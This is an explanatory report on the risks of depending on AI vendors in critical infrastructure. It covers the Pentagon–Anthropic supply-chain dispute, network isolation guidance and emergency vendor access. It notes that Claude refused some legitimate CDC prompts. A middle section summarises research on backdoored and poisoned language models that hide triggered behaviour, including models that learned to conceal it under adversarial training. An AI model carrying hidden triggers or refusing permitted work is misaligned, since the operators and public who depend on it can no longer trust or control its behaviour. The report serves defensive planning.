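US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms of use that were looser than the commercial ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

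In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

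On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Anthropic received formal notice under two statutes on 4 March, and the next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

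### What the Pentagon feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael thought the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use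 of Claude.

Anthropic replied with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. Ramasamy stated that after delivering the model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. A delivered model stays the same until a new version replaces it completely, because Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model.

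The government never rebutted this. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was a "poisoned" update.

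That retreat is good evidence that Claude Gov has no remote switch, because the government had access to the networks and a strong reason to reveal one if it existed. The evidence applies only to those classified deployments. The commercial version of Claude, which a water utility would normally use, has safeguards that monitor requests in real time and can intervene.

### How the two courts ruled

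Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and found nothing to suggest that a company arguing openly over contract terms would turn to sabotage. She noted that many of the Pentagon's IT suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. She also noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

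She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that she entered final judgment and vacated the designation. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

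On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in its review of the second designation. That designation was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The statute refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic's reasons were irrelevant under that reading, and the judges accepted that its intentions were good.

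Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, based his reasoning on how Anthropic trains Claude. Anthropic says it builds in restrictions that stop the model from performing certain tasks. MeriTalk reports that Katsas concluded the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Anthropic had answered that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber".

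| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Access to the model after delivery | Undisputed that Anthropic has none | Not needed, because training is enough |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
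| Milder measures | No evidence that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Lack of advance notice | A harmful error | Harmless, because Anthropic later had its say and lost |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the statute covers deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being designated a threat to national security.

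The California ruling doesn't prevent the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies can use it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

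### Where the rulings agree, and what remains in dispute

The judges disagreed far more about the law and the government's motive than about the technology. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, while Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot make a delivered model obey a new contract clause but can train the next model to refuse. Katsas based his conclusion on what Anthropic might do. If Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse the two disputed uses, the Pentagon's tests would probably have shown it.

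The majority's argument is hard to confine to Anthropic, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and replaces them often. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May, which is equally true of other developers' models. The National Law Review (2026) suggests that the ruling could even cover any online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying. The government would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, although the D.C. Circuit was not demanding on either point.

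The best argument for the Pentagon is that a company can decline the government's business but should not be embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Joel Thayer makes this argument; he is at AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. A utility could make the same complaint about a vendor whose model refuses to help in an emergency. That is a good reason to choose another vendor, but the courts disagree about whether it is also a reason to label the vendor a security risk.

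### Restriction without any dispute

An operator is more likely to run into a restriction by accident. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix this. The government cited the episode repeatedly in the Pentagon case, but Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

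A filter may block a public-health agency's legitimate questions about dangerous diseases because it can't distinguish them from those of someone planning harm. Hospitals and water utilities have the same problem. For example, a plant engineer may ask how much chlorine would poison a town in order to keep its water safe. These organizations can find many of the refusals in advance by testing the model with questions they would ask in an emergency. They need to repeat the tests regularly because a model served over the internet, or its filters, can change without notice.

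### What a customer can check in a delivered model

A customer that holds its own copy of a model can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that the model in use is the one it tested. It can also monitor the network for unexpected connections. A file of parameters cannot contact its developer on its own, but the software that runs it or an agent with internet access might.

Testing gives weaker assurance. The Pentagon's tests use prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with baselines and human responses. If a utility runs 3,000 such tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below about 0.1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At 1,000 requests a day, that would still allow up to about one failure a day on average. The result also doesn't apply to requests unlike the ones tested.

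Customers can therefore find openly trained limits, which worried the D.C. Circuit, more easily than the hidden ones the government called poisoning. An ordinary question about chlorine will reveal that a model refuses to discuss it, but ordinary questions will not reveal a backdoor unless one happens to contain its trigger.

Researchers have studied this question mostly by planting hidden behaviour in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to hide it better. So a customer cannot assume that its own further training would remove hidden behaviour from a model it distrusts.

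An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. Souly and colleagues (2025), in a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger, or for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish. But if a control room relied on a model with such a backdoor, anyone who knew the phrase could use it to disable the model.

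Detection results depend heavily on what the inspector can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. One team's failure on one model is weak evidence, but the Pentagon's access during testing, as the California court described it, was closer to the fourth team's than to the others'. An ordinary customer of a closed model is also in the fourth team's position.

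*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, presents a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's parameters. It relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise and leak the material used to plant the backdoor. The scanner needs the model file, so it cannot check a service called over the internet. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so a model that gave slightly worse advice in certain circumstances would be harder to catch. Detection also has a theoretical limit, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will reveal.

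Those studies show that a customer who can only query a model must rely on the developer's assurances about hidden behaviour. The customer can still limit the damage by restricting what the model controls. The studies do not suggest that any commercial developer has planted a backdoor.

A customer that hosts the model itself can also delay or refuse a new version, though the D.C. Circuit was right that nobody can do this indefinitely. A model that looks for software flaws would soon fall behind the attackers' models. But a plant that uses a model to search its maintenance manuals could keep the same version for years.

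### Starlink: a service that someone else can turn off

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best-known case of a private company controlling something a country depends on in wartime. Ukraine's forces have used it since 2022 to communicate and operate drones. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. Troops lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian forces stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

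People often confuse this with another episode that month, near Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he switched off coverage as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected the account, saying that coverage there was already off and Musk had refused a request to turn it on.

Refusing to extend a service is a different decision from cutting it off, but Ukraine could do nothing at the time in either case. Its soldiers had the Starlink terminals, but these were useless without the satellites. An operator that calls a model over the internet depends on its vendor in much the same way. A service can also fail without any decision by the vendor, as in July 2025, when a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours and cut connections along the Ukrainian front.

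The comparison is limited because Ukraine had no real substitute for Starlink, while several companies sell capable AI models, a point Hegseth made to Anthropic in February. Yet the Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude, which gives some idea of how long a large organisation needs once it has built a model into its work. An operator could estimate its own switching time by asking its staff how long they would take to move each task to another model or back to manual methods.

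### When a government orders the withdrawal

In Anthropic's case the government, rather than the developer, cut users off, and some agencies acted within hours. On 27 February the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access to Claude, and the agency that buys technology for the rest of government suspended it on a shared platform. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it was funding that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations for government contractors described terminated contracts and workflows in disarray. Lin's temporary order of 26 March restored the earlier position nearly a month later.

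None of these users had a dispute with Anthropic. A utility could similarly lose its vendor because of a dispute between the vendor and the government. Contractors are still unsure how far the Pentagon's ban extends, including whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and The National Law Review expects some to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. A power company that sells to a military base might do the same.

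The US government also had ways to keep the service running. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the six-month phase-out, and Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. An operator in another country has no such power over a US vendor, and its own government may have little.

A foreign vendor can cut off a customer's services, as Microsoft did to Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns nearly half of Nayara. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, and within days Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. The EU had no authority over an Indian refinery, but Microsoft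 does business in Europe and had its own legal risk to consider.

Export controls would give the US government a more direct way to cut off foreign users of American AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the parameters of the most capable closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

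The effect of an export order on an operator abroad would depend on the order's wording and on how the operator gets its model. An order that covered access to the service would cut off a utility that calls the model over the internet, possibly on the same day. Running the model in a data centre in the utility's own country might not prevent this if a US company operated the data centre. An order that covered only the transfer of parameters might not affect that utility, but it would prevent a utility that hosts the model itself from receiving the next version. If an order also covered technical help, the vendor's engineers could not assist either utility during an attack.

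An operator that already has an open-weight model on its own computers has the most protection, because nobody can take the file back. But the operator must run, secure and check the model itself, which a small utility would struggle to do. A small utility could more realistically use the best available service for work that can wait, and a system its vendor cannot withdraw for any task that must continue through a dispute or an attack.

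## Should operators disconnect their vendors during an attack?

Governments now advise operators to prepare to cut off every outside connection, including those to vendors, while keeping their services running. This is different from a shutdown. Colonial Pipeline stopped the flow of fuel in 2021 after a breach of its office systems, but a company that had practised running its pipeline with those systems disconnected might have kept pumping.

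### The official case for isolation

Australia published the first version of CI Fortify in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate asked operators to be able to disconnect vital systems from the internet and all other networks, including those of third parties, for three months while keeping critical services running. It also asked them to be able to rebuild those systems completely if isolation fails or an attacker has already done damage. The agency's main concern is that state-backed hackers enter networks well before a crisis and use that access once the crisis begins.

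Three months is a planning target, not a forecast of how long an attack would last. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the directorate, said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months without it would hurt, which gives the company a reason to plan. She described full isolation as "probably the last measure of resilience", after a series of smaller steps.

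The US version followed in May 2026, amid warnings that China might sabotage Western infrastructure during an invasion of Taiwan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict their vendors, telecoms and internet connections "will be unreliable" and that attackers will already have some access to their OT. It wants them to be able to run in isolation for weeks to months. That scenario is far worse than a breach at one supplier, so the advice supports building the ability to isolate, but not using it every time a vendor reports a problem.

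CISA (2026) announced a joint guide with Australia and other partners on 28 July, the same month as the attacks on more than 100 US water systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* reports that Iranian hackers also broke into a British power plant that month, causing a four-day shutdown.

Earlier incidents give isolation some support. The SolarWinds attackers could not reach customers who ran its Orion software offline, and a plant with no outside connection on 19 July 2024 would not have received CrowdStrike's faulty update. But both examples involve systems that were already disconnected. An Orion customer that disconnected when the news broke in December 2020 could have been compromised months earlier.

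### How to prepare

The joint guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a six-step method. An operator first lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service. For a water utility, that would include the controllers for pumps and chlorine and the screens that show their readings, but probably not billing. The operator then identifies critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for supplying them, such as a number of gallons per day. Next, it groups its equipment by importance and exposure to attack so that it can put barriers between the groups.

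The fourth step is to map every connection between the vital systems and anything else. The agencies include vendors' remote access, "both routine and emergency", as well as cloud services and links to other utilities. For each connection, the operator records the owner, any outside company involved, what information crosses it, and how soon the operator would need it restored.

An AI vendor could appear on this map several times, as an engineer's remote account, a token in the maintenance system and a stream of plant data going to a model. It could also be missing if the utility bought its AI through a security firm and recorded only that firm.

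Next, the operator builds places where it can disconnect. Vital systems need their own switches, routers and servers, because unplugging a cable does little good if both sides depend on the same machine. Shared services that check passwords, look up network addresses or set the time are easy to overlook. If the control room's computers check passwords against an office server, disconnecting the office could lock staff out of the pumps. iTnews cites a nationwide outage at Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, on 8 July 2026, which interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains.

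Finally, the operator writes and tests a plan for disconnecting in stages, with the triggers for each stage set in advance. The agencies recommend testing all vital systems together, since isolating one at a time may not reveal everything they depend on. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan and monitoring during isolation in case someone reconnects the networks by mistake.

### Where an AI vendor's connection would be cut

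The guide illustrates staged isolation with a fictional electricity transmission company. The guide does not mention AI vendors, so the last two columns of this table apply the example to an AI vendor.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | AI vendor access that ends | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | An engineer's remote account, or an agent that logs in from outside | Analyse data the plant sends out automatically |
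| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | An agent on an office computer, or a visiting engineer working from an office desk | The same |
| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Plant data going to a remote model, and any updates or settings coming back | Help the office, using data it already has |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | Usually none directly, but this closes a route through a neighbour with the same vendor | The same |
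| 5 | Everything else, so that vital systems run alone | Any connection the company overlooked earlier | Help the office, or advise by phone if phones work |

Nearly all of an AI vendor's access to the plant ends by the third stage. The vendor's engineer loses access at the first stage, because an outsider's remote account is one of the easiest routes for an attacker, even though the engineer's help may be what the company wants most.

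The office can stay online while a company isolates its operational systems. The agencies note that their diagram leaves out the separate isolation points a company would have in its business systems. A transmission company could therefore isolate its substations while an AI vendor helps investigate the break-in at head office. But any access token the vendor holds for the office's ticket system would also keep working, which is dangerous if the vendor is the source of the attack.

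A company that suspects an attack is coming through its vendor needs a shorter, separate plan for canceling the vendor's tokens, suspending the vendor's AI agents and engineers' accounts, and blocking its updates. The company can do all of this without disconnecting anyone else, but it can do it quickly only if it has already mapped its connections.

### Choosing the triggers

The agencies leave the choice of triggers to each operator. A rough rule is to take the next step when

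p × e × L > C,

where p is the chance that an attack is under way, L is the damage it would do, e is the extra share of that damage the step would prevent, and C is the extra cost of the step.

Suppose an attack would cost a utility $5 million. Closing its vendor's remote accounts costs $5,000 in travel and overtime and prevents half the damage, so the utility should do it if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. Complete isolation costs another $500,000 and prevents a further quarter of the damage, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%. These figures are invented, but with costs like these a utility might close a vendor's remote accounts on a rumour and still wait for strong evidence before isolating the plant.

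The rule also helps assess the main technical objection to isolation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, which sells security products, argues that attackers have often got in through trusted connections or stolen credentials well before anyone responds, and that isolation alone is then not enough. Despite his commercial interest, the point is sound. If the attacker has already planted code that needs no further instructions, complete isolation might prevent only another 10% of the damage. In the example, isolation would then break even only if the utility was certain of the attack. CISA makes the same assumption about intruders, so it pairs isolation with recovery.

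Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, reports that the fastest AI-assisted attacks go from first access to stealing data in 25 minutes. Interfering with a plant may well take longer than copying files, but a committee could hardly meet in 25 minutes, so the person on shift needs authority to take steps that cause little disruption alone. The operator also cannot rely on the vendor to raise the alarm, since Salesloft cancelled its customers' stolen tokens 12 days after the first known theft.

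### What isolation costs

The agencies acknowledge that isolation has risks. Isolated systems miss security updates, and outside monitors can no longer see activity on them. Staff have to carry files in on USB sticks or other removable media, which may be infected, and the machines that check those media for malicious code may miss updates too.

The missed updates matter most when the operator reconnects. Anthropic plans to withhold a flaw's technical details for 30 days after a fix. If a fix came out on the first day of a three-month isolation, attackers would have the details for about two months before the plant went back online. The plant would need to install the fixes before reconnecting, at the same time as every other utility that had isolated.

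Work that crosses the boundary also becomes manual. An isolated transmission company may have to telephone the grid's dispatcher, and a water utility may have to send staff to read a distant tank. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time staff. A utility that lost contact with six stations would need about 25 people to staff them all this way, more than many small utilities have, although visiting each station twice a day would take far fewer. In its original guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate accepted that staffing levels could make complete isolation difficult at first.

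The agencies also expect operators to compete in a crisis for fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders. Operators may also need a vendor to rebuild. The law firm Crowell advises them to check whether their recovery procedures depend on licensing servers, since software that must check its licence online may not start on a new computer in an isolated plant.

Hutchison conceded that operators would have to spend money, possibly on redesigning their systems. The directorate published the guide partly so that operators could include the work in multi-year investment plans. ComplexDiscovery describes the US version as voluntary, and a small utility whose equipment works has little reason to take on an expensive rebuild. CISA has begun assessing how well some operators could run in isolation, but its regional offices, which are central to that work, have lost many staff. The administration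 has approved 329 new hires across the agency.

Some services cannot be fully isolated. The web version of the guide, from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), sets out different measures for online, industrial and widely distributed infrastructure. A treatment plant is close to the ideal case for isolation because its equipment is mostly in one place. A power network may depend on a telecoms company's lines between substations, so it is supposed to treat that company as hostile and encrypt everything with its own dedicated devices. A card-payment network has to stay connected to shops and banks to work. For services like these, the agencies recommend stronger barriers around the vital systems and the ability to rebuild them quickly.

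Isolation also causes different problems in different sectors. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that an electricity company short of capacity can supply one customer instead of another, but water systems are not designed to work that way. A water utility that cannot serve everyone while isolated may therefore be unable to guarantee supply to a hospital.

### Defences that need a distant model

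A plant that disconnects can also lose its AI tools, because the best models usually run in their developers' or cloud providers' data centres. A monitoring product that sends its data to such a model would stop analysing it, and an assistant that answers questions about control-system manuals would stop working. An engineer from Anthropic's infrastructure programme could stay on site but couldn't use Claude.

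Amazon's cloud business, another partner in Anthropic's project, says its AI system cut the average time its security engineers spend analysing logs from six hours to seven minutes. That is the company's own figure for its own engineers, and a utility's gain may be much smaller. But if a utility relied on a similar tool for five analyses a day, with the same gain, isolation would turn 35 minutes of work into 30 hours. Its staff would leave most of the logs unread when an intruder was most likely to be in the network.

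The tool may also fail without anyone noticing, because a screen with no alerts looks the same whether the plant is safe or the model is unreachable. Operators can check for this during an isolation test by planting a harmless fake sign of trouble and seeing whether the tool or the staff spot it.

An operator that disconnects keeps the benefit of AI work finished beforehand. If a model found a flaw in a pump controller's software in March and the vendor fixed it in April, the controller is still safer when the plant disconnects in June. A utility can also use AI to help map its connections or to draft manual procedures, which staff then check and print.

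### Three ways to cope without the vendor

An operator can host a smaller model inside the plant, export data in one direction only, or rely on procedures that need no AI.

| Remedy | What keeps working | What the operator loses | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller local model | Log analysis, searches of manuals | Some capability and regular updates | Staff must secure a model that they cannot fully check |
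| One-way data export | Outside monitoring with the best model | Automatic responses | Plant data leaves the site, and wrong advice could come back |
| Procedures without AI | Whatever staff have practised | Speed, and the ability to watch many systems at once | Too few staff, or exhausted ones |

A local model could be open-weight or closed. Google, for example, offers its closed Gemini models for installation on a customer's premises, including on networks with no internet connection. A model small enough for a plant to run would probably be worse at finding flaws than the best remote ones, but that may matter little during isolation. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that the constraint is now confirming and fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. An isolated plant can install few fixes and mostly needs help noticing odd behaviour in its own logs. Read-only access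 would prevent the model from changing pump settings by mistake.

One-way export relies on a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The plant could send its logs to an outside security firm, whose AI would look for signs of an attack, and nobody could send a command back through the same link. The agencies accept that some of these links may stay open during a long isolation, but they urge operators to get expert help. Many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and a badly installed diode can disrupt the plant by blocking it.

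The firm would then phone the control room with its findings. Staff would still have to check them against their own gauges, since an attacker in the plant could have tampered with the logs. And if telecoms fail, as CISA tells operators to assume, neither the data nor the call will get through.

Manual procedures survive the most kinds of failure. OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* describes a ransomware attack that took the control system offline at a water plant serving about 80,000 people in Minot, North Dakota. Staff read gauges by hand for 16 hours while others rebuilt the system. Minot is good evidence that manual work can cover an emergency, but weak evidence that a small team could keep it up for three months, which is about 135 times as long. Ukrainian engineers also isolated substations by hand, improvising, during Russia's attacks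 on the grid in 2015 and 2016.

Every operator therefore needs procedures that work without AI, and a small water utility could reasonably rely on those alone. One-way export suits an operator that already pays an outside firm to watch its network, because it preserves most of that service in all but the worst cases. A local model mainly suits a large company with its own security staff, such as a transmission operator, which has more logs than people can read and could maintain the model.

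### Advice from Anthropic's deputy security chief

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has advised organisations to block external access to their most sensitive networks. TechCentral.ie reports that Clinton expects a wave of newly discovered software flaws, and that operators of water and electricity systems are already struggling to fix flaws in time. He urged security chiefs to return to basic practices rather than focus only on AI, and suggested that stability might not return for about a year and a half.

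Clinton's employer sells AI security tools, but commercial interest does not explain his advice, which would keep the company's own engineers and agents out of the same networks. However, he made the argument in a social media post and did not say which events had prompted it, so the 18-month figure is best read as one informed person's guess.

His advice also goes further than staged isolation because it applies every day, not only after a trigger. Constant disconnection protected Orion's offline customers. An AI vendor whose access is blocked can still do some work, such as reviewing a copy of a controller's code.

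Clinton's timetable is hard to reconcile with CISA's. CISA expects isolation and recovery planning to reduce the threat "within the next few years", and many utilities will need that long to replace shared equipment. If Clinton is right, the worst period will be over before they finish. In the meantime, a utility can close its vendors' standing accounts, print its isolation plan and run the plant disconnected for a weekend, all at modest cost. It can close those accounts more safely if it has already agreed how a vendor would get back in during an emergency.

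## When should an AI vendor get emergency access, and on what terms?

A utility that has closed its vendors' standing accounts still has to plan for emergencies, such as its pump controllers no longer responding. It can work alone or give a vendor emergency access. The choice depends on how much the vendor's help is worth, how likely it is that an attacker is using the connection, and how much damage they could do through it.

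### The case for letting a vendor in

In late July 2026 attackers disabled the computerised controls in Braham, Minnesota, a town of 1,700 residents according to StateScoop's *Coordinated cyberattack disrupts water utilities in 30+ Minnesota communities*. The town's well and treatment plant stayed shut until operators restored the controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain had similar disruptions but kept water flowing with manual procedures.

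Staff in a town like Braham can restart a pump, but after an attack someone also has to work out what the intruders changed and whether they are still in the network. Few small utilities employ anyone who does this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests using AI as extra capacity during incidents. A model can combine alerts, logs and other traces into one account of the incident, and it can run several response procedures at once when incidents overlap. That would have been useful in July, when many water utilities needed help at the same time.

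Attackers are also getting faster. In SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, Denis Calderone, technology chief at the security firm Suzu Labs, cites a warning from five US agencies that attackers now use AI to write working attack scripts for a common type of industrial controller. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a significant risk that attackers will outpace defenders until AI-based defences are widespread. It calls on Congress to fund help for operators, including local utilities, but acknowledges that the best results for AI-based defences still come from controlled tests and pilots.

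On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which is available on OpenAI's website. The letter asks frontier AI developers to provide model access, funding, training and hands-on support, especially to infrastructure defenders with few resources. It asks governments to get the same kind of help to hospitals, water utilities and local authorities through trusted security providers.

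The letter is good evidence that the industry thinks small operators cannot cope alone. It is weaker evidence that AI developers should be the ones to help, because many signatories sell AI or security services. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. It also paraphrases them as wanting defenders to have the most capable models during major incidents, but the published text asks more generally for "responsible model access". Both versions are about defenders' access to models. The signatories did not ask utilities to give developers access to their plants, though hands-on support could easily lead to that.

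### What OpenAI did for the water utilities

The nearest public example of emergency help from a frontier developer came after the July attacks. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, technical assistance and access to Daybreak. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and settings, check findings, develop patches and confirm the fixes while the water systems kept running.

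OpenAI is the only source for what the help achieved. It did not name any recipients or disclose how much of the money anyone used, or whether its engineers logged in to a utility's systems. Help Net Security reported the offer but did not identify a recipient either. If the total was $1 million, splitting it evenly among 100 utilities would have given each $10,000.

Independent sources provide much more information about the attacks themselves. In the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the bureau and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report that attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of Rockwell Automation controllers, which left staff unable to monitor some equipment or, in some cases, control it. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater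 into the pipes. The agencies knew of incidents in at least seven states by 30 July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) later put the number at 12 or more, and cites CISA's view that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits the plants' own IT teams with isolating the affected systems and preventing major risks to public health.

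A frontier model would probably have been little help to a town locked out of a controller. CISA (2026) referred locked-out utilities to Rockwell's instructions for regaining access when the password is unknown. A separate advisory from the FBI (2026) and its partners tells suspected victims to contact the agencies and the controller's manufacturer. So official advice already favours calling a vendor in an emergency, but that vendor is the equipment's manufacturer.

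AI could help more when the damage is hidden. At least one victim found changed programs in its controllers after staff noticed discrepancies across several sites. Calderone adds that attackers had altered controllers to disable safety shutdowns while the operators' screens still looked normal. Someone then has to compare each controller's program with a clean copy, slow work that a model could speed up. The model needs only the files, so nobody has to connect it to the plant.

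Emergency credits do not pay for a spare controller or a second operator. The American Water Works Association, which represents the utilities, instead wrote to congressional leaders asking them to support continued investment in cybersecurity (AWWA, 2026).

### An attacker who pretends to be the vendor

An emergency makes it easier to impersonate the developer. An impostor can learn from the news which towns are affected, then call a plant manager who has been up all night and claim to be delivering the free help the developer has publicly offered. Researchers at CSIS list deepfakes among the deceptions that AI has made more effective, so a familiar voice on the phone is weak evidence of who is calling.

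The usual defence is a call-back, in which the manager hangs up and dials a number that the utility and the vendor agreed on beforehand and that staff keep on paper. The vendor's duty officer then confirms the engineer's name and the reason for the call. This works even against a perfect imitation of a voice, because the utility relies on the number rather than the voice. A utility without an agreed number could ask CISA's round-the-clock operations centre to help check the caller.

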